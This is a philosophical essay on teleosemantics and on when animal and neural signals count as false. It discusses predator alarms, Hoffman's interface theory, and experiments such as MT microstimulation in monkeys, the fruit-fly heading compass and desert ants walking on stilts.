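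Functional content also explains how a signal can be dishonest. In one of Shea and colleagues' examples, males advertise their quality with a display that reduces their payoff, and females gain only from mating with high-quality males. The display reduces a low-quality male's payoff more, but he sometimes produces it anyway. At one equilibrium, females accept half the males that display, and half of those males are of low quality. Because a displaying male may be of either quality, the display has no true-or-false content on the probability measure. Its functional content is "high-quality male" because both sides beat their baselines only when the male is of high quality. When a low-quality male displays, the content is false, and if a female then mates with him, he has deceived her.

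In another example from Shea and colleagues, the baseline has an odd consequence. There are three equally likely states but only two signals, so the sender uses one signal for the first two states. The receiver's response to it yields a payoff of 7 in the first state and 4 in the second. The baseline is also 4, so the functional content includes only the first state. By the definition, the signal is false whenever it occurs in the second state, although this is the best code available with two signals. If the response yielded 4.5 in the second state, the content would be "first or second state", and the signal would always be true. Half a unit of payoff seems too small a difference to decide whether a signal is true or false. They present their definition as one possible formulation with unsolved problems, and suggest that such contents may be precursors of the richer kind found in language.

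### A predator, or a risk of one?

The alarm is true almost all the time if its content is "the risk of a predator is above 1 per cent". At the best threshold, the probability of a predator is exactly 1 in 101, and it is greater at every higher reading. If the sensor works and predators are as common as they used to be, every alarm is true.

The definition of functional content can't exclude this reading, because the content it assigns depends on how we divide the world into states. Suppose the two states are "risk above 1 per cent" and "risk at or below 1 per cent". When the alarm sounds, the risk is above 1 per cent, and fleeing has an average payoff of about −0.89, which is better than the baseline of −0.95. The functional content is now "risk above 1 per cent". Shea and colleagues meet a similar difficulty in another example, and say they have no settled rule for when to treat several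 states as one.

The risk is already 5 per cent before anyone looks at the sensor, so an alarm that meant only that the overall risk was above 1 per cent would be true even if it sounded at random. The alarm must instead mean that the risk *given this reading* is above 1 per cent. But then it is mainly about the state of the sensor, much as the light at Three Mile Island was about the solenoid, and a needless escape would never show that the alarm had been wrong.

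For an alarm with only one use, "predator" seems the better answer. Fleeing at high readings helped earlier animals only because predators were sometimes present, but the high readings don't explain why fleeing from predators helped. Neander uses this kind of asymmetry to argue that we see the chair and not the light. The asymmetry doesn't prove that the content is "predator", but it is a reason to prefer that answer.

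With a different animal, we might have reason to prefer risk as the signal's content. Suppose the signal varies in strength, and the animal needs a stronger signal to leave its food when it is hungry. The receiver's response then balances the danger against the food lost by fleeing, and it can do this properly only if the strength of the signal matches the danger. The same would be true if the signal were combined with other clues, such as a smell. On Buckner's theory, the signal's content would also depend on how the animal corrected itself. If needless escapes led it to distinguish predators from logs more sharply, its signal would be about predators. If it changed only when predators became more or less frequent than usual at a given signal strength, the signal would look more like an estimate of risk, which could be too high or too low.

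### Cautious signals and cautious responses

The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse called the general point the *smoke-detector principle*. People put up with a smoke detector that goes off when they burn toast because one that never did would miss some fires. Nesse argued that selection has set defences such as anxiety, pain and vomiting in the same way. Many panic attacks may therefore be false alarms from a system working as selection shaped it to work.

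Martie Haselton and David Buss extended the idea to judgement in their *error management theory* (2000). They argued that where one kind of mistake has regularly been more harmful than another, selection should produce a bias towards the less harmful kind. Their best-known example is that men tend to overestimate women's sexual interest. On their account, ancestral men lost more by missing a chance to reproduce than by being rejected.

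If missing a predator is worse than fleeing needlessly, an animal should act cautiously, but it doesn't follow that it must have a false signal in its head. Suppose the sender in the alarm example passes on the sensor's reading instead of sounding an alarm, and the receiver flees if the reading is above 0.17. The animal flees on the same occasions as before, so its expected loss is still 0.58. But nothing now represents a predator as present when there isn't one, because the signal only gives the reading and the caution is in the receiver's response. Ryan McKay and Daniel Dennett argued similarly in 2009 that many supposed cases of useful false belief could be cases of cautious action.

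Both designs produce the same needless escapes, so selection can't favour either one on that basis. If sending a detailed signal takes extra resources, selection may favour the simple alarm. If the animal can use the detail for something else, selection may favour the measurement. The argument that some errors do more harm than others therefore shows that selection *can* favour signals that are usually false, but not how often it does.

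### Senses that measure what matters to the animal

Kathleen Akins argued in 1996 that the senses are *narcissistic*, meaning that their responses depend on how things affect the animal, and that their function isn't to describe the world as it is. Unlike thermometers, receptors for warmth and cold fire much faster when the temperature first changes and then settle down, and their response depends on what the skin has just been touching.

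If you put one hand in hot water and the other in cold, and then both in lukewarm water, the lukewarm water will feel cool to the first hand and warm to the second. If the signals from each hand represent the water's temperature, at least one hand's signals must be wrong. But an animal often needs to know whether its skin is heating up or cooling down, and how urgently it should move. Receptors that respond strongly to change provide this information more directly than a thermometer would. The nerve endings in the cornea work in a similar way.

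Akins concluded that such senses may not represent anything. A weaker conclusion fits her evidence equally well: they represent conditions as they relate to the animal. "This is cooling my skin" is true of the first hand and false of the second, though both are in the same water. "Too hot to hold" can also be false, for instance when a chemical in chilli peppers activates heat receptors in the mouth. The alarm is narcissistic in Akins's sense because its threshold depends on how much a predator or an escape would harm this animal. The threshold affects when the alarm sounds, but whether the alarm is true still depends on whether a predator is there.

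So the evidence about temperature receptors is mainly a reason to be careful about which contents we assign to their signals. It counts against any theory that a single receptor's firing rate represents a temperature in degrees, but it doesn't rule out error.

### Does fitness beat truth?

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman goes much further than Akins. In *The Interface Theory of Perception*, he argues that perceptions that accurately describe the world are "generically driven to extinction" by equally complex perceptions tuned to fitness. He compares perception to a computer desktop. A folder icon helps you find a file, but the file isn't a small folder, and it needn't be stored where the icon is.

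The argument rests on simulations, and *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) describes how they work. Each simulated animal starts with a random rule for turning features of resources into perceptions, which it uses to choose resources. The animals that collect the most are more likely to reproduce, with occasional mutations. After many generations, the rules that preserve the structure of the world have almost died out.

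Berke and colleagues illustrate the reason with an imaginary frog that lays its eggs in slightly salty water. The eggs die if the water is too fresh or too salty. A frog with an accurate sense of salt would perceive these two kinds of pool differently. But the difference is useless for laying eggs, so Hoffman's theory predicts that the frog will see how good a pool is rather than how salty it is, and both kinds will look the same to it.

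In *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth*, Martínez rebuilds the model with numbers. An animal chooses one of three resources. Each has a visible feature with a value between 0 and 1, such as a banana's colour on a scale from green through yellow to black. The animal's visual system turns each value into one of four signals. Martínez follows Hoffman in calling a set of signals *realist* if they can be ranked so that a higher-ranked signal always means a higher value. The animal always picks the resource with the highest-ranked signal.

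If bananas always got more nutritious as the value rose, the best set of signals would be realist. But if nutrition peaks at 0.5 and falls on both sides, the best realist signals give an average payoff of only 0.48. If one signal can cover both a slightly green and a slightly black banana, the average rises to 0.67. The realist animal does worse because its top-ranked signal has to include every value above a certain point, so it prefers a black banana, worth nothing, to a fairly green one worth 0.41.

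Much of this difference comes from the rule for choosing. Suppose the realist animal has three signals, for values below 0.35, between 0.35 and 0.65, and above 0.65, but is allowed to prefer the *middle* one. The probability that at least one of three bananas falls in the middle range is 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66, and the average payoff there is about 0.86. If none does, the average payoff is about 0.17. Altogether this gives

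0.66 · 0.86 + 0.34 · 0.17 ≈ 0.62

The signals are still in the same order as the colours, yet most of the disadvantage has gone. The disadvantage came mostly from a rule that made the animal choose the highest value when it needed a medium one. The signals tuned to payoff still do slightly better because they don't use any of their range on a difference the animal can't exploit.

In 2021 Chetan Prakash, Hoffman and colleagues published the "fitness beats truth" theorem, a general result comparing two strategies. An agent using the *truth* strategy works out which state of the world is most probable and acts as if it were the actual one. An agent using the *fitness* strategy chooses the act with the highest expected payoff across all possible states. The theorem implies that the fitness strategy consistently does better.

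The alarm example shows why this is correct and how little it proves. The truth strategy uses the threshold that makes the fewest errors and has a loss of 3.41, while the fitness strategy uses the threshold with the lowest loss, 0.58. But the fitness strategy relies on the real probability of a predator at each reading, and an animal that got these probabilities badly wrong would flee at the wrong times. The strategy therefore still requires accuracy about the world, though an animal using it doesn't act only on the most probable state.

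Perceptions tuned to payoff are also not clearly false. If a frog sees a pool as good for its eggs, and the pool is good for its eggs, teleosemantics gives no reason to call the perception mistaken. As Martínez points out, "truth" in this debate means truth about features that don't depend on the animal, and signals could still be true or false about what is useful to it. Hoffman seems to reject this too. According to a rejoinder to the philosopher Jonathan Cohen, published in Leiter Reports' *More on whether evolution really selects for veridical perception* (2019), perceptions are just good enough to beat the competition, and are accurate about neither objective features nor fitness. But a signal that is only good enough can still have a correctness condition, as the alarm does. Cohen argues in *Perceptual representation, veridicality, and the interface theory of perception* (2015) that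 Hoffman's case depends on misunderstanding what perceptual representation is.

### More than one goal

The simulations assume that the animal uses a perception for only one thing, and Berke and colleagues think the results depend mostly on this assumption. Suppose the frog also eats fly larvae, which are most nutritious in fresh water. If very fresh and very salty pools look the same to it, it can lay eggs successfully but can't find the best food. If its perception were tuned to food instead, it could find the best larvae but would have trouble choosing where to lay eggs. To do both, the frog needs something closer to an accurate sense of salt.

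The argument also requires that perception doesn't change with the goal. If the frog's eyes could switch to a different set of signals whenever it got hungry, each set could be tuned to one payoff. Berke and colleagues reply that perception often stays the same when goals change. A stick doesn't look much different when you stop wanting firewood and start wanting a weapon. In their simulations, the difference between accurate perceptions and those tuned to fitness disappeared as the number of independent goals increased.

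Averaging all the payoffs into one and saying that perception is tuned to the average would not save Hoffman's view, because an animal never acts on an average goal. When a predator appears, an apple's value for throwing matters, not its average value for throwing and eating.

Martínez reaches a similar conclusion with a model based on bark beetles. The animal has two responses, each best in a different context. The sender has no information about the context, so it can't determine which response is better. It does best by signalling the objective value and leaving the choice of response to the receiver. Angelucci and colleagues, in *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception*, change the environment instead of the goal, and find that at least partly accurate perception is then more successful in Hoffman's own model.

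The same effect appears when the alarm is used in two contexts. Suppose a needless escape means a loss of 1 when the animal is beside its burrow and 10 when it has found a rare meal. Each situation occurs half the time, and only the receiver knows which one it is in. If the signal passes on the sensor's reading, the receiver can flee at readings above 0.17 at the burrow and above 1.32 at the meal, for an average loss of about 1.35. If the signal can only be an alarm or silence, the best arrangement is to sound the alarm at readings above 1.32 and have the receiver act on it at the meal but always flee at the burrow. The average loss is then about 1.54. The detailed signal gives a lower loss because the receiver can decide how cautious to be in each situation.

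These results support the claim that the more uses a signal has, the more its usefulness depends on matching something that stays the same across those uses. They don't support the broader claim that we see the world exactly as it is. An animal with many uses for salt still gains nothing from perceiving a feature that makes no difference to any of them. And the signal in a simple reflex, with one use and a fixed response, may never be under pressure to do more than warn of danger.

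### Two kinds of failure

Tyler Burge's objection, in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), would stand even if selection always favoured accurate signals. He argues that accuracy and practical success are different norms, so no account of biological function can explain what it is for a perception to be accurate. Biological function concerns survival and reproduction, which are a separate matter from whether a perception matches the world, even if matching usually helps. As Vicente explains in a critical discussion of his arguments, Burge holds that representing accurately is a natural function but can't be reduced to a biological one. Burge doesn't think that accuracy depends on human attitudes.

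The alarm might seem to prove his point, since it is false 89 per cent of the time and an animal with an alarm that was true more often would do worse. When a log sets off the alarm, the sensor is working, the threshold is where it should be, and fleeing is the right policy, so it is hard to see what biological standard the alarm has failed to meet.

Defenders of teleosemantics can accept all of this except the last step. On Papineau's account, a signal is true if the condition holds for which the behaviour it causes is appropriate, whether or not that behaviour succeeds. An animal that flees from a real predator and falls into a ravine has acted on a true signal. Truth and success are therefore different things on this theory too. Past success determines which condition the signal has to match.

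Something can fail to perform its function without being defective. Millikan's example is sperm, whose function is to fertilise an egg. Nearly all of them fail, and usually nothing is wrong with them. An alarm caused by a log fails in a similar way, because its function is to get the animal away from a predator and there is no predator. The signal was false even though the policy that produced it was good.

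Burge could reply that this explains only why the alarm was useless, and that calling it inaccurate adds something the biology doesn't contain. The reply is somewhat persuasive for a signal with one use, because the alarm is useful on exactly the occasions when it is true. We could replace "false" with "no help this time" and lose very little.

But the replacement doesn't work well for signals with many uses. Suppose an animal's visual system estimates how far away a branch is, and the animal uses the estimate to jump, to reach for fruit and to judge whether a rival is close enough to attack. A safe landing, a meal and an avoided fight are different benefits, but in each case the estimate was close to the actual distance. If selection preserved the estimating mechanism for that reason, the mechanism's function is to match distances, and an estimate that is too high fails at that function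 even when the animal doesn't move.

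## Experiments in which a neural signal goes wrong

An animal that overestimates the distance to a branch may jump too far and miss it. An animal may also miss because its foot slips, so the miss alone isn't good evidence that the estimate was wrong. Researchers can get better evidence by making a signal wrong on purpose and watching what the animal does.

### The separation test

Experiments of this kind have four steps:

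1. Find a signal that normally varies with some condition in the world.
2. Separate the two, either by changing the signal directly or by altering the animal's body so that the usual link between them breaks.
3. See whether the animal's behaviour suits the actual condition or the condition that normally goes with the signal.
4. Check that injury, surprise or general excitement wouldn't have had the same effect.

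If the behaviour follows the signal, the animal is acting as it normally would in a different situation from the one it is in.

This is stronger evidence than *decoding*, which means working out a condition from recorded activity. *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990) describes a case in which decoding worked very well. The neurons were in MT, an area of the monkey's brain where more than 90 per cent of neurons respond selectively to the direction of movement. Monkeys watched a cloud of dots in which some moved together while the rest jumped about at random. They then looked at one of two lights to report the direction, and got a drink if they were right. The task was harder when fewer dots moved together. Newsome and colleagues calculated how well an observer could do the task using only the firing of one neuron and an imaginary partner neuron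 that preferred the opposite direction. For 76 per cent of the 60 neurons they recorded, the percentage of dots this observer needed to move together was within a factor of two of what the monkey needed.

But the monkey's brain might have made no use of those neurons. A doctor can work out a patient's heart rate from the thumping in the chest, though the body doesn't use the noise to control anything. Damaging MT gives some evidence that the brain does use it. When Newsome and colleagues destroyed two or three square millimetres of MT with a toxin, one monkey needed three to eight times as many dots to move together on the affected side to judge their direction, but could still judge the orientation of stationary stripes as well as before. As they point out, though, MT might only have been keeping some other area active. To find out whether the monkeys relied on the direction the neurons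 signalled, researchers had to change that direction.

### Adding dots that aren't there

Neighbouring neurons in MT tend to prefer the same direction of movement. Newsome and colleagues put an electrode into a cluster of such neurons and applied a tiny current on half the trials, in random order. They tested whether stimulating a cluster that preferred upward movement would make the monkey report upward movement more often.

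They tried this at 62 sites in three monkeys. The current significantly changed the monkeys' judgements at 30 sites, and at 29 of these it made them choose the cluster's preferred direction more often. The effect was the same as making an extra 7.7 per cent of the dots move in that direction at one site, and an extra 20.1 per cent at another.

Suppose the cluster at the first site prefers upward movement, and 5 per cent of the dots are moving down. With the current on, the monkey chooses as it would if about 2.7 per cent were moving up, so it is more likely to choose wrongly and lose its drink. If the cluster's firing has the content "upward movement there", the firing is false. When the dots are moving up, the same current makes the monkey more likely to be right, so the movement of the dots determines whether the signal is true or false.

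The current's effect shrank or disappeared when the dots were in a part of the view that the stimulated neurons didn't cover. If the current had simply made the monkeys look towards one of the lights, it should have worked wherever the dots were. Ditterich, Mazurek and Shadlen (2003) let monkeys answer as soon as they were ready, and found that stimulation sped up choices of the preferred direction and slowed down choices of the opposite one. We would expect this if the rest of the brain weighed the signal as evidence, in which case the signal would also have the kind of flexible receiver that Cao requires.

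### A wrong heading or a new goal

Fruit flies have a compass in the brain, a ring of cells called EPG neurons. A patch of activity moves around the ring as the fly turns. *A vector-based strategy for olfactory navigation in Drosophila* (2026) reports that the patch stayed aligned with the fly's heading while the fly followed the edge of an odour plume, with the wind as the compass's landmark.

Green, Vijayan and colleagues (2019), in *A neural heading estimate is compared with an internal goal*, separated this signal from the heading in tethered flies that walked in a straight line for hundreds of body lengths. When the researchers briefly rotated the patch by activating neurons chemically, the flies slowed down and turned in the direction that would return the patch to its earlier position. The flies had been on course before the rotation, so this turn took them off course.

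As a simplification, we can write the turn as

turn = goal − estimated heading

Suppose a fly is walking north, its goal is north, and an experimenter rotates its heading estimate 30 degrees clockwise. The difference between the goal and the estimate is now −30 degrees, so the fly turns 30 degrees anticlockwise. If the offset lasted, the fly would keep walking 30 degrees west of north while its heading estimate remained north.

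The fly's brain also has a signal for the goal. Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal*, describe a circuit that compares this signal with the heading estimate. When they activated some of the cells that carry the goal signal, flies walked in directions they had chosen. Westeinde, Kellogg and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming a head direction signal into a goal-oriented steering command*, report that three groups of cells make the comparison. Each group has its own copy of the heading signal, shifted by about 120 degrees from the others. One group makes the fly turn right, another makes it turn left, and the third makes turns faster when the fly is far off course. These cells are consumers of the heading signal in Millikan's sense.

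According to the formula, the fly turns 30 degrees to the left whether we rotate its goal 30 degrees anticlockwise or its estimated heading 30 degrees clockwise. But a fly with a rotated heading estimate has a false descriptive signal, while a fly with a rotated goal has a new directive signal and carries it out correctly. We can't tell these cases apart by watching the turn, so we need to know how each signal normally behaves. The heading signal changes whenever the fly turns, whereas a goal can stay the same through many turns.

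In *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila* (2025), researchers activated neurons that carry signals to the compass about how fast the fly is turning. At the same time, they imaged the compass and recorded from DNa02, a neuron whose activity predicts large turns. They could therefore study the path from a displaced heading signal to the control of movement directly, instead of inferring it from how the fly walks.

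### Licking in the wrong place

The hippocampus of a mouse contains *place cells*, each of which fires when the animal is in a particular location. In *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior*, Robinson, Descamps and colleagues (2020) trained mice to run along a 2-metre virtual corridor with their heads held still. A mouse earned sugar water by waiting in a reward zone for three seconds and licking at least three times. If it licked more than ten times elsewhere, the trial ended. Trained mice succeeded on about 61 per cent of trials.

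In each session, the researchers recorded about 600 neurons and identified the place cells. They then used light to activate selected place cells as the mouse crossed the middle of the corridor. When they targeted cells that normally fired in the reward zone, about 15 of them responded on average, and the mice licked more at that point than before. This result comes from 12 sessions with eight mice. Licking didn't increase when the researchers targeted cells that normally fired at the start of the corridor, or when they activated a larger number of neurons that weren't place cells.

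Reward-zone cells normally fire while the mouse is licking, so their activity might mean "lick now" rather than "this is the reward zone". If start-zone cells signal that the mouse is near the start, stimulating them should make it keep running. In sessions where these cells were stimulated, the mice spent more time beyond the reward zone than they had before stimulation, and they overran it more often than mice in the reward-cell sessions did. A signal meaning "lick now" can't explain this, though one meaning "keep running" could.

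The corridor stayed visible, so the activated cells had to compete with accurate signals from the eyes. The stimulation also suppressed some other place cells, and afterwards many cells fired in different places from before. Robinson and colleagues think it also activated some neurons outside the layer they were imaging. The experiment is still good evidence that place cells guide behaviour, but the mice may have gone wrong partly because the stimulation disrupted their map, and not only because it marked the wrong location on it.

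A false signal can also affect what an animal learns. In 2013, Steve Ramirez, Susumu Tonegawa and colleagues reported that they had given mice a memory of something that never happened. In these mice, hippocampal cells that were active in one box made a light-sensitive protein. The next day, the researchers put the mice in a different box and shocked their feet while using light to reactivate those cells. When the mice returned to the first box, they froze in fear, although they had never been shocked there. Control mice without the light-sensitive protein froze less.

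This experiment contains two errors at different times. During the shocks, the reactivated cells signalled the first box while the mouse was in the second. Later, when the mouse was back in the first box, the same cells presumably signalled its location correctly, but its false memory linked that box to the shocks it had received in the second.

### Better than expected

Wolfram Schultz found that many dopamine neurons in monkeys fire when juice arrives unexpectedly. If a cue has already predicted the juice, they respond to the cue and not to the juice, and if the predicted juice doesn't come, their firing drops. In 1997, Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague proposed that these neurons signal a *reward prediction error*:

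δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward the animal has just received, V(s) is the future reward it expected in its previous situation, V(s′) is what it expects in the new one, and γ is a number up to 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. If δ is positive, things have gone better than expected, and the animal should raise V(s) by a fraction of δ.

Elizabeth Steinberg, Patricia Janak and colleagues tested this in rats in 2013. They first taught the rats that a tone predicted sugar water, then presented the tone together with a lamp, followed by the same sugar water. Rats usually learn little about the lamp, because the tone already predicts the sugar and δ is close to zero. But when the researchers used a laser to activate dopamine neurons as the sugar arrived, the rats learned as if the reward had been greater than expected. When the lamp later came on alone, they looked for sugar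 more than rats that had received the stimulation at other times.

Whether the dopamine signal was false depends on its content. If its content is "that was better than expected", it was false, since the sugar was just what the tone had predicted. (This correctness condition is unusual because it concerns the relation between the world and another of the rat's own signals.) If its content is "raise the value of what came before", it was satisfied, because the rats did exactly that. It would have been unsatisfied if, say, a drug had blocked the learning. The researchers can be said to have misused the signal, but a signal can be both misused and false, like a fire alarm that someone sets off to empty a building.

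The most natural answer is that the signal has both descriptive and directive content, like Millikan's pushmi-pullyu representations. On this view, the descriptive part was false and the rats carried out the directive part. However, rats will press a lever to have their dopamine neurons stimulated. If the stimulation was itself a reward, the outcome really was better than expected and the signal was true. Melissa Sharpe and colleagues reported in 2017 that such stimulation can also help rats learn that one neutral cue follows another, with no reward involved. That makes it less likely that the stimulation was acting simply as a reward. But it also raises doubts about whether the signal's content is "better than expected", because "something unexpected happened" would also explain the result.

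The false signal led the rats to expect sugar after the lamp, and this expectation matched their training, in which the lamp had come before sugar on every trial. In another part of the study, the researchers withheld the sugar and activated the dopamine neurons when it should have arrived. These rats kept looking for sugar longer than other rats did, and in this case both the signal and the expectation were false.

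### Newts with rotated eyes

A signal produced by an electrode or a laser can look more like a forgery than a mistake. If someone pushes the needle of a fuel gauge with a finger, the reading is false, but the gauge's own mechanism didn't produce it. In experiments with altered bodies, the animal's own mechanisms produce the signal.

In the 1940s, Roger Sperry surgically rotated the eyes of newts by 180 degrees and left the optic nerve intact. Light from above now fell on the part of the retina that had received light from below, and front and back were likewise swapped. When Sperry held food above and in front of a newt, the newt struck below and behind. The newts kept striking in the wrong direction for months. People who wear inverting goggles, by contrast, can learn to reach accurately within days.

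Sperry also cut the optic nerves of frogs and rotated their eyes before the nerves grew back. The frogs recovered their sight, but it was upside down and back to front. The fibres seem to have reconnected according to where they came from in the retina, whether or not this helped the frog catch prey.

The newts' retinas and muscles were working normally. If selection preserved the connections between them because strikes landed where the prey was, each rotated eye sent a false signal about the prey's position. Because the newts didn't learn, the mapping from retina to muscle stayed the same for as long as Sperry watched, and the strikes stayed wrong. Unlike the newts, a driver who discovers that the wires on a fuel gauge are swapped can get used to it.

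### Ants on stilts

Desert ants of the species *Cataglyphis fortis* wander widely in search of food and then walk straight back to the nest, often across ground with no landmarks. To do this, an ant must track the direction and distance it has travelled. It gets the direction from the sky. In 2006, Matthias Wittlinger, Rüdiger Wehner and Harald Wolf tested an old proposal that it gets the distance from its steps.

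Researchers trained ants to walk 10 metres along a channel from the nest to a feeder. At the feeder, they glued pig bristles to some ants' legs as stilts and cut other ants' legs down to stumps. They then gave each ant a piece of food and put it in a second channel parallel to the first. When an ant has walked what should be the distance home, it turns around and paces back and forth in search of the nest entrance. The second channel had no nest, so every ant searched, and the researchers took the centre of its search as its estimate of the distance. Later, they tested the ants on stilts and stumps again, after the ants had walked out from the nest on their altered legs. Each group had 25 ants.

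| Legs on the way out | Legs on the way back | Median distance at which ants searched |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 10.20 m |
| Normal | Stilts | 15.30 m |
| Normal | Stumps | 5.75 m |
| Stilts | Stilts | 10.55 m |
| Stumps | Stumps | 10.25 m |

Injury doesn't explain the results, because it should have made the ants on stilts walk a shorter distance. Measuring distance by time doesn't explain them either. Normal ants walked at about 0.31 metres a second, so they would take about 32 seconds to cover 10 metres. Ants on stilts walked slightly slower, at 0.29 metres a second, and would have covered only about 9.4 metres in that time. Ants probably don't measure distance by the energy they use, since other experiments had already shown that they judge distance well whatever load they carry. The movement of the ground past their eyes has only a small effect on their estimates.

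The measured change in stride length doesn't fully account for the overshoot on stilts. In high-speed films of other ants, stilts lengthened a stride from 13.0 to 14.8 millimetres, about 14 per cent, but the ants on stilts overshot by 50 per cent. The researchers got a closer prediction, 14.25 metres, only by assuming that ants on stilts walked much faster than they did on average. The prediction from stride length alone worked better for the stumps, which shortened a stride by about a third. The difference between the predicted and observed distances there wasn't statistically significant.

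### What the odometer gets wrong

Teleosemantics can describe the ant's mistake in the same terms as the beaver's splash.

- *Vehicle.* This is some state of the ant's nervous system that changes with each stride. The experiment didn't identify the cells involved, so the vehicle is inferred from the behaviour.
- *Producer.* The odometer adds up strides on the way out and subtracts them on the way back.
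- *Consumer.* The homing system keeps the ant walking until the remaining distance reaches zero, and then starts the search.
- *Content.* The nest is so many metres further on. This is what had to be the case for walking on to have got earlier ants home.
- *Error.* The ant on stilts walks further than its odometer registers.

The signal was about right at the start. The ant had walked to the feeder on normal legs before storing the distance, and gluing bristles to its legs didn't change how far away the nest was. The error built up on the way back. Ants on stilts went 15.30 metres before searching, while normal ants went 10.20, so each metre the odometer registered was actually about 1.5 metres. When an ant on stilts had covered 10.2 metres, its odometer had registered only 6.8, so the signal's content was that the nest was still 3.4 metres ahead. For the ants on stumps, the remaining distance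 reached zero while the nest should still have been more than 4 metres away.

A rival description doesn't mention the nest. The ant takes a certain number of strides on the way out, takes the same number on the way back, and then turns round. Nothing went wrong on this description, because the ant on stilts took the right number of strides, even though they were long.

The rival description is too simple. *Estimation of homing distance in desert ants* explains that the odometer takes account of both the number of strides and their length, which varies with speed and load. If ants only counted strides, an ant taking shorter steps under a heavy load should stop short, but ants judge distance well with a load. The odometer therefore corrects for changes in stride length that would make a simple count inaccurate, which is a reason to think that it is for measuring distance. The stilts presumably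 caused errors because they changed stride length in a way this correction doesn't cover.

But a defender of the rival description can replace "the number of strides" with "the sum of registered stride lengths". The revised description fits the behaviour, and the ants on stilts still did nothing wrong by it. It may be all we need to predict where an ant will turn round. Whether content explains anything beyond that is a separate dispute. The revised description gives no reason, though, to call 15.30 metres too far. On Millikan's theory, it is too far because taking matching strides helped earlier ants only when it brought them to the nest.

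The ants that wore stilts in both directions are more puzzling. They searched in almost the right place, yet if the odometer under-registered their steps at the same rate as before, it had registered only about 6.7 metres when they reached the feeder. On a historical theory, the signal at the feeder meant that the nest was 6.7 metres away, which was false, and the ants got home because the odometer made the same error on the way back. On a theory that relies on what makes the ant succeed *now*, the same signal could mean 10 metres, and so be true, because an ant on stilts will walk that far in response to it. Both theories fit the measured distance of 10.55 metres.

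### Have neuroscientists observed representations?

Thomson and Piccinini (2018), in *Neural Representations Observed*, argue that neuroscientists routinely observe and manipulate neural representations, and that representations are therefore as real as neurons. In their view, philosophers have been wrong to treat representations as something a theory posits to explain behaviour. They compare the question with a nineteenth-century dispute about whether nerve fibres form a continuous network or belong to separate cells. Better stains and microscopes settled that dispute, and researchers could check that these methods worked without first deciding who was right about nerves.

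They set out three criteria for a sensory representation:

1. The signal carries information about something outside the system.
2. A range of similar signals corresponds systematically to a range of similar external states.
3. The system uses the signals to guide behaviour.

The criteria for motor representations are that the signal correlates with a *future* state of the body or its surroundings, that a range of signals again corresponds to a range of states, and that the signals cause movements that bring about those states.

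The work on MT meets the sensory criteria well. The neurons that Newsome and colleagues recorded carry information about direction, their preferred direction shifts in an orderly way from one column of cells to the next, and changing their firing changes the monkeys' choices. The fly's compass meets the criteria about as well. The ant's odometer is a weaker example, because Wittlinger and colleagues inferred the signal from where the ants stopped. Still, the ants are perhaps the clearest case of an animal's own mechanism going wrong.

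Thomson and Piccinini define a sensory representation of P as a state that a system has the *function* of producing, so that the state carries information that P and can guide behaviour with respect to P. But function isn't one of the three things their criteria require experimenters to establish. An experimenter can use an electrode to find out what a signal varies with and what it does, but not what its function is. So the experiments establish causal control over the animal, but not the content of the signal.

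The separation test makes this difficulty worse, because even a perfect result can't by itself rule out rival contents. The ants' behaviour followed the registered strides and not the distance, and we took this as a sign that their signal about distance was false. But we would expect the same behaviour if the signal had been about strides all along, and therefore true. The monkeys' choices likewise followed the firing in MT and not the dots, which fits both a false signal about the dots and a signal that was never about them.

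Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022), in *What does it mean to represent?*, agree that a representation must be able to occur without the thing it represents. Otherwise it is like the second domino in a row, whose fall is a sign that the first one fell, though we can explain the fall of the third without mentioning the first. The separation experiments show that neural signals meet this condition, since the monkey's neurons can fire for upward movement when nothing is moving up. But Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya also require that the animal be able, at least in principle, to discover its mistake. Sperry's newts missed their food for months without adjusting, so by this standard their signals were probably wrong only from Sperry's point of view. The ant's search isn't a clear sign of discovery either, because ants with normal legs search in the same way when they have walked the expected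 distance and the nest isn't there.

Premise 3 doesn't depend on that requirement, but it does need evidence about the signal's function, and in some of these cases there is plenty. An ant that took as many strides home as it had taken out would gain nothing from doing so if it missed its nest. A newt has to strike where the prey is, wherever the image falls on its retina. It is therefore fairly easy to say which condition the behaviour had to suit, and that the signal was false when the experimenter broke its link to that condition. This is much harder for the dopamine neurons, even though the researchers could switch them on at will, because we know less about what the learning they drive is supposed to get right.

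## Whether content explains anything that physiology does not

When an electric current in a monkey's brain makes the monkey misjudge which way dots are moving, every step from the electrode to the monkey's eye movement is electrical, chemical or mechanical. A physiologist who traced every step could predict the eye movement without asking whether any signal was true. So even if neural signals have contents, it isn't obvious what those contents explain.

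Dretske illustrated the worry with a soprano whose high note shatters a glass. The note may be part of a meaningful word, but the glass breaks because of the note's pitch and loudness. It would still break if the word meant something else or nothing. Neurons seem to be like the glass. They respond to the chemicals that reach them, and the same chemicals have the same effect whether the signal that released them was true or false. Teleosemantics seems to make the problem worse by tying content to the past. Swampman's neurons have no evolutionary past, yet they would move his muscles just as Davidson's neurons moved Davidson's.

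### Is a relay a representation?

Downey (2017), in *Predictive processing and the representation wars*, sets out William Ramsey's version of the worry, the *job-description challenge*. Before we call part of a system a representation, we have to show that it plays a role we would recognise as representing even without a theory of representation, and that treating it as a representation helps explain what the system does. Downey's example of a failure is a stone rolling down a hill. Saying that the stone wants to reach the bottom and believes that rolling is the best way to get there adds nothing to the physical explanation.

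Ramsey thinks most of the cells neuroscientists call detectors don't qualify as representations either. A detector fires when a certain condition holds, and its firing makes something else happen. Ramsey calls this the role of a "reliable causal mediator or relay circuit". The firing pin in a gun has a similar role. Pulling the trigger moves the pin, and the pin sets off the round, but nobody thinks the pin represents the trigger.

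Appealing to selection or design doesn't obviously help. Downey argues that teleosemantics can tell us *what* a representation represents only after we have established that it is a representation. A defender can reply, as against Wu, that being a representation just is having the right history and use. The gun is an awkward case for that reply, because its makers designed the pin to strike when someone pulls the trigger. The reply would seem to make the pin's strike false if the gun goes off because someone drops it, when it seems enough to say that the gun misfired.

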